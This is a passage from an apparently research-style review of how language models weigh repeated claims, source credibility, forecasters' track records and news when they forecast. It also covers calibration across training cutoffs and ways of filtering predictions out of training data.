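A second copy of either kind was enough to make every model favour social media over the government. In the takeover example, a columnist who copies another adds no evidence, while an independent one doubles the odds. The models did almost the reverse, reacting strongly to a second copy but weakly to a second source. The weak reaction may be right here, because two users who post identical tables have probably copied each other. But seeing the same post twice doesn't justify a shift of 30 points. A search tool that fetches five pages carrying the same news agency story puts five copies of that story's forecast into the prompt.

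The researchers tried instructing the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Training worked better. They kept one copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, unchanged as a "teacher" and trained another copy, the "student", to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

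where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term teaches the student to treat a table that appears twice as the teacher treats a table that appears once. The first term keeps the student's other preferences in place.

The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the tests used governments and social media users. In the original model, repeating an unsourced claim shifted the model's preference between that claim and a government's by 46 points. After training, and with a prompt asking the model to consider credibility, the shift was just under 10 points. When no claim was repeated, the model's preference for governments over unsourced claims also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

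The student learned to give no weight to a second copy of a claim. But its training examples contained only copies, never a second source that had checked the claim independently, so it may have learned to ignore real confirmation too. The experiments also required an immediate choice between two answers, and a model that could reason first might notice that it was reading the same post twice.

### A source with nothing to contradict it

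A forecast in a prompt is often the only one on its subject. A search for whether a small company will survive the year may return one forum post, and the model must then either rely on it or decline to answer. *The SMeL Test* includes a similar choice. The researchers used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of an encyclopaedia, a newspaper, fan fiction and other sources. Each document came with a web address, and the prompt told the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

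In one task, a model had to answer a factual question when only an unreliable document contained an answer, and the correct response was to abstain. In the second, a reliable document gave a different answer from the unreliable one. In the third, the model had to summarise what a reliable and an unreliable document said about the same subject, leaving out anything found only in the unreliable one. Here are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document was in the style of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

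| Model | Fan fiction alone | Encyclopaedia contradicts it | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, almost always chose the encyclopaedia when the two documents disagreed, but almost always used the fan fiction when it was alone. The summaries fit the same pattern, because the fan fiction added a fact that the encyclopaedia didn't contradict. So o3 could evidently tell the sources apart, but it mostly acted on the difference when it had a better answer to give.

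Models sometimes identify a source as unreliable and then use it anyway. In its plan for one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and that it should use the story's details only if another document supported them. No other document did, but the summary still included the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program". In a test with real news articles, by contrast, the same model made errors 24% of the time, largely because it was too cautious. It answered "I don't know" to 22% of the questions, even where it had identified the Reuters article as the more trustworthy of the two.

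### Forecasters with known records

Models do better when the prompt shows how reliable a person has been. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village where two people forecast the river level each week. The prompt listed 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes. One person had been right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than a coin toss. Six models then estimated how likely a new forecast was to be true.

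All six models gave a forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster. The difference ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5 27B, with GPT-5 at 19.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 37.8. If the two possible outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a forecast should get about 90% credence from someone who is right nine times in ten and 50% from someone who guesses, a difference of 40 points. Qwen and Sonnet were close to that difference, while Llama and GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, gave the forecaster's track record at most about half the weight it deserved.

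Guan also asked about matters the forecasters' record didn't cover, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever. Five of the models still favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points, and only Llama gave the record almost no weight. The five may have given it too much weight, since skill at predicting river levels is little evidence of knowledge about fevers. As described in the section on evidence, the superforecasters' record on geopolitics didn't carry over to AI progress.

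The method a forecaster claimed to use also affected some models' judgments. When the better forecaster credited an "intuitive sense" of the river instead of a measuring post, the advantage on questions like the one about the fever fell from 19.2 points to 10.5 in Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 26.0 to 11.4 in Qwen, even though the 20-week record was the same. Reading a measuring post may suggest a careful observer, but it is little evidence of skill at diagnosing a fever, so a discount this large is hard to justify. A model that reasons this way could underrate a forecaster who has an excellent record but can't explain it, like the diplomat with a justified feeling about ceasefires.

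The wording of a claim also affects how readily models accept it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) worded false statements such as "London is the capital of France" in 19 ways, put them into prompts, and analysed the answers of 16 models (*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*). The models accepted a claim more often when it was attributed to an authority such as the World Factbook, and less often when it was worded with "might be" or "my brother believes".

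Those reactions make sense, but the models were also more likely to accept claims phrased as commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") or in the tone adults use with small children. Neither style has anything to do with whether the claim is true. If the results carry over to forecasts, a forecaster who honestly writes "might" will influence a model less than one who tells readers to remember that a crash is coming. The results may not carry over fully, because Du and colleagues kept only facts the models already knew, and nobody knows the outcome of a forecast yet.

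### Why some experiments find almost no effect of the source

One large experiment found that models hardly distinguish between news outlets. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a given country and year. They then told each model that a particular outlet had given a certain figure, and asked it the question again. The 132 outlets ranged from reliable to unreliable according to a combination of several published ratings.

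In comparisons with the same question and size of error, the more reliable outlet had the larger effect on the model's answer 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 both scored 51%. An outlet's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, but that effect was also tiny.

This seems hard to reconcile with *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), which found that 12 models had strong preferences between articles with the same content but different sources. Larger models had stronger preferences, and instructions to ignore these preferences mostly failed. The preferences could also be sensible. When the models recommended papers on health and medicine, they chose those labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time, but they chose that journal only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

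Part of the explanation is that choosing between sources magnifies small preferences. A model that finds one newspaper slightly more credible than another can pick it every time if the articles are otherwise identical. Ashkinaze and colleagues instead showed the model one outlet at a time and measured how far its answer moved, so a slight preference would produce only a slight difference. The results for o3 in *The SMeL Test* show the same contrast within a single model. The range of sources also matters, because a government registry and a random username differ more in credibility than two news sites do.

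But the models in Guan's study also judged one person's claim at a time, and the source had a large effect. The difference is probably that Guan's prompt contained the forecaster's record, whereas the models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study had to recall an outlet's reliability. Models can do this to some extent. When the researchers asked them to rate each outlet before reconsidering their answers, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, and the size of their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. So the models seem to have usable information about sources, but they don't reliably apply it unless prompted to consider it.

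Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, provide further evidence that models have learned how credible different news sources are. They showed models images of the same articles under different newspaper mastheads, and the models' credibility judgements closely followed professional ratings of the eight outlets. The masthead was bound to matter, since the prompt asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The experiment shows that a model can rate a newspaper when asked, but not that it would discount the newspaper's forecasts.

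A model may also give more weight to the source when it has little other information. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models as they chose products, hotels and other things for users. The models still chose an item that met one fewer requirement about two-thirds of the time if it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a disliked one. Supplying missing information about the items reduced this preference. A bare forecast leaves out nearly everything a reader would want to know, so a model choosing between two bare forecasts may rely heavily on the outlets' names. If the model finds only one forecast, the outlet's name may hardly matter.

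### What news does to a forecast

News articles mix facts about the present with other people's guesses about the future, and a forecaster needs to separate them. Karkar and Chopra's 150 questions fell into six categories of 25. Here is how many each model answered correctly.

| Model | Finance, without and with news | Entertainment, without and with news | All 150, without and with news |
|---|---|---|---|
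| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11, 14 | 17, 14 | 95, 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12, 13 | 17, 10 | 94, 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10, 17 | 16, 11 | 99, 94 |
| GPT-5 | 14, 15 | 13, 14 | 94, 99 |

The news snippets didn't reliably improve the models' answers. They helped all four models on finance, though two got only one more question right each, and they hurt three of the four on entertainment. Over all categories, three models did slightly worse with news and GPT-5 did slightly better, but these changes of three to six questions in 150 could easily be luck.

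In the tariff example from the first section, headlines that called a rise "likely" raised the model's probability from about 15% to 65%, which made its correct answer wrong. An update that large implies a likelihood ratio of more than 10. It would be justified only if such headlines appeared more than ten times as often when tariffs went on to reach 150% by the deadline as when they didn't. Journalists write about possible tariffs in both cases, and several headlines may repeat one official's remark. The headlines also described a possibility, while the question required a government to put the tariff into effect by the end of June.

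Another of Karkar and Chopra's examples, which they call recency bias, is less convincing. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model without news answered no and gave 0.34, apparently meaning a 34% chance of yes. Given news of "record highs" and strategists' targets of 6,100, it answered yes at 0.54 and was wrong. But that change takes a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3, which is within the range that seemed reasonable for a stranger's forecast, and a forecaster who gives 54% should expect to be wrong almost half the time.

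Extra text can also change how a model interprets a question. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news snippets, a model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme. When given the snippets, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it answered as if the question were about truckers.

### More coverage, higher forecasts

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how news affected forecasts on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which only 15% resolved as yes. Their forecasting systems searched 17.4 million news articles, using only those that a web crawler had collected before the forecast date. The systems rated the articles for relevance, summarised the highest-rated ones and took the median of five forecasts.

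| Forecasting system | Average forecast | Brier score | Brier score without the average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no articles | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with articles | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.134 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with articles, cautious version | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.126 |
| Hermes 3 8B, no articles | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.119 |
| Hermes 3 8B, with articles | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.117 |

The last column follows from the paper's figures, though the paper doesn't report it. A Brier score includes the square of the average excess, which is the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. For Qwen with articles, the excess is 0.49 − 0.15 = 0.34, and its square, 0.116, makes up nearly half of the score. Subtracting 0.34 from every forecast would remove that part of the score.

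After correcting for the excess, the scores with and without articles are almost the same, so the articles worsened the scores mostly by making events in general look more likely. They also made the models slightly better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. But forecasting 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than any of these systems before the correction, and prediction market prices scored 0.074.

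Lu and Zhang also report that forecasts averaged 0.20 with no articles and 0.46 with three to five. These averages appear to come from different questions, and events that nobody writes about may be less likely to happen, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the articles. The rise from 0.33 to 0.49 is better evidence because it comes from the same 500 questions.

This optimism probably arises because journalists write about a merger when it might happen, and seldom report that two companies have no plans to merge. Most of the articles would exist whether or not the merger went ahead, so a model that counts each one as evidence for the merger will overestimate its likelihood. Even adding five balanced articles on the subject raised average forecasts by 0.03 to 0.07.

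The cautious version of Qwen had instructions to consider base rates and discount speculative coverage. Its Brier score was much better than that of the ordinary version with articles, but it also used a stricter filter and kept at most five articles instead of ten. The improvement could come from the instructions, from reading less, or both. The cautious version still did worse than Qwen with no articles.

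Another method kept the ordinary filter but made a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, which suggests that part of the problem comes from reading many articles together. Labelling the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or common outlets made almost no difference to the forecasts, as the work of Ashkinaze and colleagues would suggest.

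Models can also react too little to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, matched 1,613 news items to questions on Metaculus and compared how far models and human forecasters changed their forecasts. The models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, generally changed theirs too little after one item. When the researchers showed them all the news so far and asked which way the forecast should go, the two larger reasoning models more often said "up" where the humans hadn't changed their forecasts. The human benchmark is imperfect because the researchers chose each news item by its similarity to a comment on the site, and the forecasters may have been reacting to something else. But the "up" answers fit Lu and Zhang's finding that many articles together push forecasts up.

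All of these forecasting models except Karkar and Chopra's four are small, and the best systems of 2026 can't have the full bias. On Lu and Zhang's questions, an average forecast of 0.49 would by itself add 0.116 to the Brier score, more than the market's entire score, so no system with that bias could match superforecasters. GPT-5 had a slightly better average Brier score with news (0.21) than without it (0.23). A stronger model could get such a result by recognising which articles contain only speculation, or by lowering all its forecasts when it reads the news. These two methods would produce similar scores on questions where most events don't happen.

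## Whether absorbed predictions harm a model's calibration

A model can match its training text perfectly and still forecast badly. Suppose 70% of the documents about a certain kind of event predict that it will happen, but only 20% of these events happen. If nothing in the text distinguishes the events that happen from those that don't, training pushes the model's probability for each event towards 70%.

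When events happen at a rate r and a forecaster gives every one of them the probability f, the expected Brier score is

r(1 − r) + (f − r)²

The first term, 0.16 here, is the error that comes from being unable to tell the events apart. The second is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero for a forecaster who says 20% and 0.5² = 0.25 for a model that repeats the text. That model's total score is therefore 0.41. The last column of this table gives the average training loss on the word that indicates whether the event will happen.

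| Forecast | Expected Brier score on the events | Average training loss on the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Of the three forecasts, the one that best predicts the events is the worst at predicting the text. A model that knew nothing and always said 50% would forecast the events better than one that had learned the text perfectly. Answering yes or no instead of giving a probability makes the forecasts even worse. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise has an expected score of 0.62, where higher is worse, and one that always gives the more common answer scores 0.80.

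*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a model as calibrated if the pieces of information it produces with probability z appear, on average, in a share z of naturally occurring language. The paper shows that such a model should be expected to state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

Text can be informative even if a model that repeats its predictions scores badly. Suppose the 70% is an average, with 90% of documents predicting each event that happens and 65% predicting each event that doesn't. A model that uses those shares as its probabilities scores 0.34, which is still worse than always saying 50%, but it ranks every event that happens above every event that doesn't. Someone who knew that 90% indicated an event would happen and 65% indicated it wouldn't could make perfect forecasts. Learning this requires data on outcomes, though, which documents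 written before the events don't contain.

### Why the training cutoff should matter

For events before a model's training cutoff, later reports can outnumber the old forecasts. If 70 of 100 documents predict that a merger will close, and 900 articles then report that it collapsed, only 7% of the documents predict that it will close. If the merger is still pending at the cutoff, the share stays at 70%. The harm should therefore be greatest for questions that were open at the cutoff, and perhaps for events from the last few months before it, which people haven't finished writing about. Long-range forecasts are the extreme case, since writers have spent years predicting what AI will do by 2030 and nobody can yet report that they were wrong.

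This is an inference from how training works, and it could be wrong in two ways. A model might learn from tense and dates to distinguish forecasts from reports, so its calibration on open questions would suffer less. Later reports might also correct old forecasts less than the merger example suggests, because few journalists report that a predicted crash never happened. In that case, old forecasts could distort a model's answers about the past as well.

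### Well-calibrated answers about facts

*Base models*, which have had only pretraining, are often well calibrated on factual questions. The evidence usually cited for this, from Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), mostly concerns multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, where one token gives the whole answer.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to open-ended questions. They had a model answer the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from four families on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned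 step by step first. Models with further training for chat weren't reliably calibrated in any of these styles.

Their explanation resembles the one by Kalai and colleagues in the first section, in which pretraining removes any miscalibration that is easy to correct. To correct it, the model has to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is hard when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet, which would explain why step-by-step reasoning breaks the calibration.

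But this guarantees only that the model matches its text, so good calibration on trivia doesn't show that its forecasts are well calibrated. In the earlier example, lowering the forecast from 70% to 20% would nearly double the loss, from 0.61 to 1.19. Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that the model is hard to improve on each set of test questions separately, which they find plausible when a set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. Trivia quizzes with correct answers meet that condition, but next year's news doesn't, because no pretraining text resembles it.

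A commenter on dynomight's *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023) argued that a model's stated probabilities would be calibrated only if the people who wrote numbers in its training text were calibrated too. The commenter accepted that a model might be calibrated if someone had it continue a story many times and counted how often an event happened, but a model asked for a probability writes a number instead. Another commenter added that if people always rounded to the nearest 10%, the model would copy the rounding. Dynomight, who had found the calibration of base models intuitive, said he was "100% convinced" that it was surprising.

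Asking a model to forecast through a story may be no better than asking it directly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave models news articles and asked them to write a script in which two famous forecasters discussed a forecasting question on the day it resolved. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.199 this way and 0.135 when asked directly (lower is better).

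There is also some direct evidence that word frequency distorts a base model's probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) looked at prompts containing two numbers that should affect the model's probabilities, and used a corpus of three trillion tokens to estimate how common each number was. The more the two numbers differed in frequency, the worse the base models' calibration tended to be. In models with further training, the correlation was reversed. Handling numbers in a prompt is very different from predicting elections, but the result is still relevant because how often a number appears on the web has no bearing on the question.

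### What later training does to calibration

Most people use models that have had further training after pretraining, which usually makes calibration worse even when it makes answers more accurate. One reason is that reinforcement learning rewards individual answers, as Wagner and Abend point out, so a model gets the most reward by always giving the most likely one, like the people guessing a biased coin in the first section. Measuring its confidence by sampling its answers would then give 100%. In practice, trainers limit this effect by penalizing the model for moving too far from its pretrained version.

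Tests can encourage overconfidence too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. It also cites experiments in which chat models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer coming from the user, which suggests that the chat format may be partly responsible for overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had tested chat models only in that format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the training.

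Further training can also make a model's confidence depend on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the chat version's answers varied more from one paraphrase to another.

A chatbot's bad forecasts are hard to blame on absorbed predictions. In 2023, dynomight gave GPT-4 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Events that GPT-4 called 20% likely happened 35–40% of the time, and events it called 80% likely happened 60–75% of the time. These forecasts were too extreme in both directions, whereas hype in the training text should have pushed them all up. Pundits who flatly predict that things won't happen could account for the forecasts that were too low, but so could reinforcement learning alone.

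### Forecasts on either side of the cutoff

If the cutoff argument is right, models should do worse on events after their cutoff, especially in calibration. Li, Li and Cong (2026) came close to testing this in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them news or the market price. Here are the Brier scores for questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and for those that resolved from the end of June 2025.

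| Model | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |

Every model did better on the later questions, which is the opposite of what should happen if the argument is right. But the later questions were probably easier. The two Qwen models have an October 2023 cutoff, and the paper counts all the questions in both periods as later than that. They still improved by 0.021 and 0.030, about as much as the Claude models did.

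Some of the later questions also resolved before the newer Claude models' training cutoffs, including about 480 that resolved before Sonnet 4.6's cutoff in January 2026. Opus 4.1's cutoff was in March 2025, so its results are the least affected by this overlap, and it had the best score.

The researchers also split Opus's Brier scores into parts. The part that measures miscalibration, like the (f − r)² in the formula above, fell from 0.023 on the earlier questions to 0.012 on the later ones. The part that measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones got worse. Opus seems to have become more cautious about events it knew nothing about. The uncertainty ranges for the two miscalibration figures overlap, so the improvement may not be real, but there is no sign of the deterioration expected from the cutoff argument.

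The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so Opus's probabilities were typically about 11 percentage points away from the observed frequencies. In the example of the 70% and the 20%, the gap is 50 points. If Opus repeats the hype in its training text to that extent, it must do so on only a small share of these questions.

Absorbed forecasts should matter most for famous events, because Polymarket has many small markets and hardly anyone publishes predictions about most of them. Li, Li and Cong grouped questions by how much money people had bet. Among the earlier questions, the Claude models did slightly better on the biggest markets than on the smallest, by 0.005 to 0.026. Among the later questions, they did worse on the biggest, by 0.005 to 0.019. The researchers conclude that prominent events are easy when a model can remember them and hard when they are new. The same pattern would follow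 from the cutoff argument, since prominent events attract the most forecasts. But Qwen2.5 32B shows the same reversal even though, according to the paper, it couldn't have memorised either set, which counts against both explanations.

A different set of questions makes recall look much more important. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 208 Manifold questions, each with at least 75 traders. Eleven of the models had some questions that resolved before their cutoff, and all eleven were more accurate on those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those that resolved after it, and GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 51%. Reports of outcomes evidently help, but a model that had read no reports and absorbed no forecasts would also do badly after its cutoff, so the fall doesn't show whether absorbed predictions do harm.

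Evidence of harm would be models doing worse than if they knew nothing, and there is a hint of this. A model that knew nothing would give the true statement a higher probability than the false one in about half of all pairs. The five small models in the study did so in only 39% to 45% of pairs, so whatever they had learned steered them slightly wrong. Misleading predictions could explain this, but so could a preference for the status quo, if the more surprising outcomes in this set were more often the true ones. The models' errors are also probably correlated, which makes the five low figures weaker evidence than they appear.

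The two studies can't easily be combined to judge how well models forecast from memory. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.189 on the later Polymarket questions, better than the 0.217 for giving every question the base rate. On the Manifold questions it scored 0.273, worse than always saying 50%. The mix of questions could explain most of the difference between these scores. On Polymarket, one answer (presumably "no") was right about 68% of the time, while the Manifold outcomes were almost evenly split. Forecasting 32% for every question would score about 0.22 on the Polymarket set and 0.29 on the Manifold set.

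### False memories

A model that has read many confident forecasts of an event might later falsely remember that it happened. This would be one way for absorbed predictions to do harm. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) studied how such memories affect forecasts, but not where they come from.

Researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,300 Polymarket questions that resolved in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model whether it remembered the outcome and, if so, what the outcome was and what details it recalled. They counted a memory as partly correct if the outcome was right but the details contained clear factual errors. For each question they wanted a model to forecast, they then found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model had remembered those.

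Forecasts were worst where the model had misremembered similar events. Squared error was about 0.20 higher with ten wrong memories than with ten partly correct ones, but only 0.07 higher with ten cases in which the model remembered nothing. Fully correct memories were no better than partly correct ones. Remembering the wrong outcome therefore seems to be much worse for forecasting than forgetting it.

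The comparison holds the model and the question fixed, so the relationship between memory and forecasting isn't just a result of weak models forgetting more or some questions being harder. The relationship disappeared when the researchers replaced the ten similar questions with random or unrelated ones. But as the researchers acknowledge, memory errors and forecasting errors could have a common cause, such as thin coverage of a subject in the training text. The paper also doesn't make clear which questions its comparison of wrong and missing memories covers. For questions that are still open, it measures error as the distance from the market price, because there is no outcome yet.

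It is still a guess that absorbed predictions cause models to misstate what happened. One could test this by checking whether the wrong outcomes models give are the ones people had expected. If models tend to name the favourite as the winner when an outsider won, absorbed forecasts would be the obvious cause to suspect. Poor recall would be enough to explain the errors if the wrong answers named favourites and outsiders alike.

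### What the leaderboards measure

The best-known scores tell us less about training text than one might hope, because the systems that earn them don't forecast from memory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the leading system on its ForecastBench in July 2026 came from Cassi AI, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing it with two-year-old human forecasts. (Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people.)

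Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters usually see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much seeing that price improves a forecaster's score. Scores are on the benchmark's own scale, 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for difficulty, and higher is better.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Score |
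|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price in the prompt, the baseline models did barely better than someone who had never heard of the event. These figures are medians over 30 rounds of testing, so they probably understate what the newest models can do. Still, they suggest that a typical model's score on these questions comes mostly from the price and little from what the model absorbed in training.

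Bots have also improved quickly on Metaculus. Wilson reports that the team of top bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and had almost closed the gap by the summer of 2026, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. These systems can also search for news. Their scores show that any harm from absorbed predictions doesn't prevent a good forecasting system from reaching the level of experts. The scores don't measure that harm, and searching could hide much of it. Measuring it would require training two models on text that is identical except that one version leaves out the forecasts, then comparing the models on events after the cutoff.

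### Good forecasts in the training text

Absorbed predictions could also improve a model's forecasts. Web text contains market prices and the forecasts of skilled crowds, as well as those of pundits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that models may match human forecasters by copying them. One of their examples is a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model trained in 2024 could have read the odds and the arguments. Paleka and colleagues see this as a problem for comparing models with people, but it would help a user who only wants a good forecast.

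Models copy market prices they can see. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, then the best model on ForecastBench, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. On 26 of 122 questions, the model gave exactly the market price.

There is much less evidence that models copy market prices from memory. Douven looked up each Manifold market's price on each model's cutoff date. The market beat every model. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.273 against the market's 0.132. Most of that gap would have disappeared if the models could reproduce the prices. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because some markets opened only after a model's cutoff, but leaving out the doubtful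 cases hardly changed the result. Perhaps a price that appears on one web page for a few weeks is too rare in the training text for a model to memorize. The experiments on repetition suggest so, and they also suggest that a model would learn a slogan on thousands of pages more strongly.

The other argument for absorbing forecasts is that individual errors might cancel out. If many commentators judge independently, some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and a model that learns from all of them could end up close to the truth. Suppose that n people each estimate a probability, that their estimates share a bias b and vary around it with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The expected squared error of their average is then

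b² + σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

For 100 people with no bias, independent errors and a typical error of 30 points (σ = 0.3), the expected squared error of the average is 0.0009, so the average is usually within a few points of the truth. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.045, a typical error of about 21 points, and adding another 10,000 people would hardly reduce it. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias at all. Commentators who read the same reports have correlated errors, and if most people who write about some kind of event expect it to happen, the whole sample is biased.

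Bare predictions also give no probabilities to average, so a hundred flat statements that an event will happen average to 100%. Market prices avoid this problem because they are numbers, and because traders who disagree with a price have a reason to move it.

Averaging several models also does not reliably remove the predictions they absorbed. On 94 questions that resolved after all 15 models' cutoffs, the average forecast of Douven's models scored 0.313, worse than always saying 50%. Li, Li and Cong found that the correlation between two Claude models' errors rose from an average of 0.53 on the earlier questions to 0.75 on the later ones. They attribute this to shared caution about unfamiliar events, though models trained on much the same text could also have absorbed the same mistaken forecasts.

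## Filtering, weighting and labelling the training data

Developers choose what a model reads, so they could deal with unsupported predictions before training begins. If a forum post reads "The bank will fail by June", developers could delete it, make it count for less, put its source and date in front of it, or rewrite it as a report that somebody made this prediction. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on forecasts. The evidence comes from related problems, such as keeping medical knowledge out of a model or teaching it which country a fact belongs to.

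### Removing predictions

A filter first has to find the predictions. *Automatic Detection of Relevant Information, Predictions and Forecasts in Financial News* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that picks out forecasts by their tenses, time expressions and the way these combine. On news items that researchers had labelled by hand, its choices overlapped almost completely with theirs (0.982 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the system isn't designed to separate forecasts with reasons from those without, which is probably harder because the reason may be several paragraphs away.

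Many predictions also appear in documents about something else. An article on a bank's quarterly results may end with one sentence predicting that the bank will fail by June, and deleting the article would remove the results too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this problem by filtering individual tokens. To keep medical knowledge out of their models but leave biology in, they used a classifier to mark medical tokens, then either left those tokens in the text but ignored them in the loss, or replaced them with a placeholder.

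For the same reduction in medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did. Token filtering could also remove much more medical knowledge. Training on unfiltered text would have taken only about 1/7,000 of the compute to reach the level of medical knowledge that the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) had after token filtering, and about 1/30 to reach the level it had after document filtering.

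For forecasts, it might be best to exclude their tokens from the loss but leave them in the text. This would avoid training the model to assert that the bank will fail, but the model would still read the claim before predicting the next sentence. If the article later describes the bank's collapse or recovery, the model could learn how such forecasts relate to what follows. Rathi and Radford caution that a model may also learn something about the excluded tokens this way, which matters more for dangerous knowledge than for a forecast.

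Filtering may help less than it seems to when all the documents agree. Suppose 100 documents predict that a bank will fail, none predicts that it will survive, and a filter removes 99 of the 100. The share of documents predicting failure is still 100%. The filter helps only because a model learns less from one document than from 100.

Adding text may work better than removing it. When Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, they flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Adding about 1% of text about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, and doing both worked about as well as adding the text alone. By analogy, adding a small amount of careful forecasting might help a model more than removing every careless forecast. The analogy is loose, though, because training text can change how a model behaves, which is what Tice and colleagues measured, but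 not whether a bank fails.

A model that had read no forecasts also wouldn't know what people expected, so it couldn't explain why so many banks were preparing for a recession in 2023. It might make worse forecasts too, because expectations affect events. For example, a company's shares can fall after good results if investors had expected better ones.

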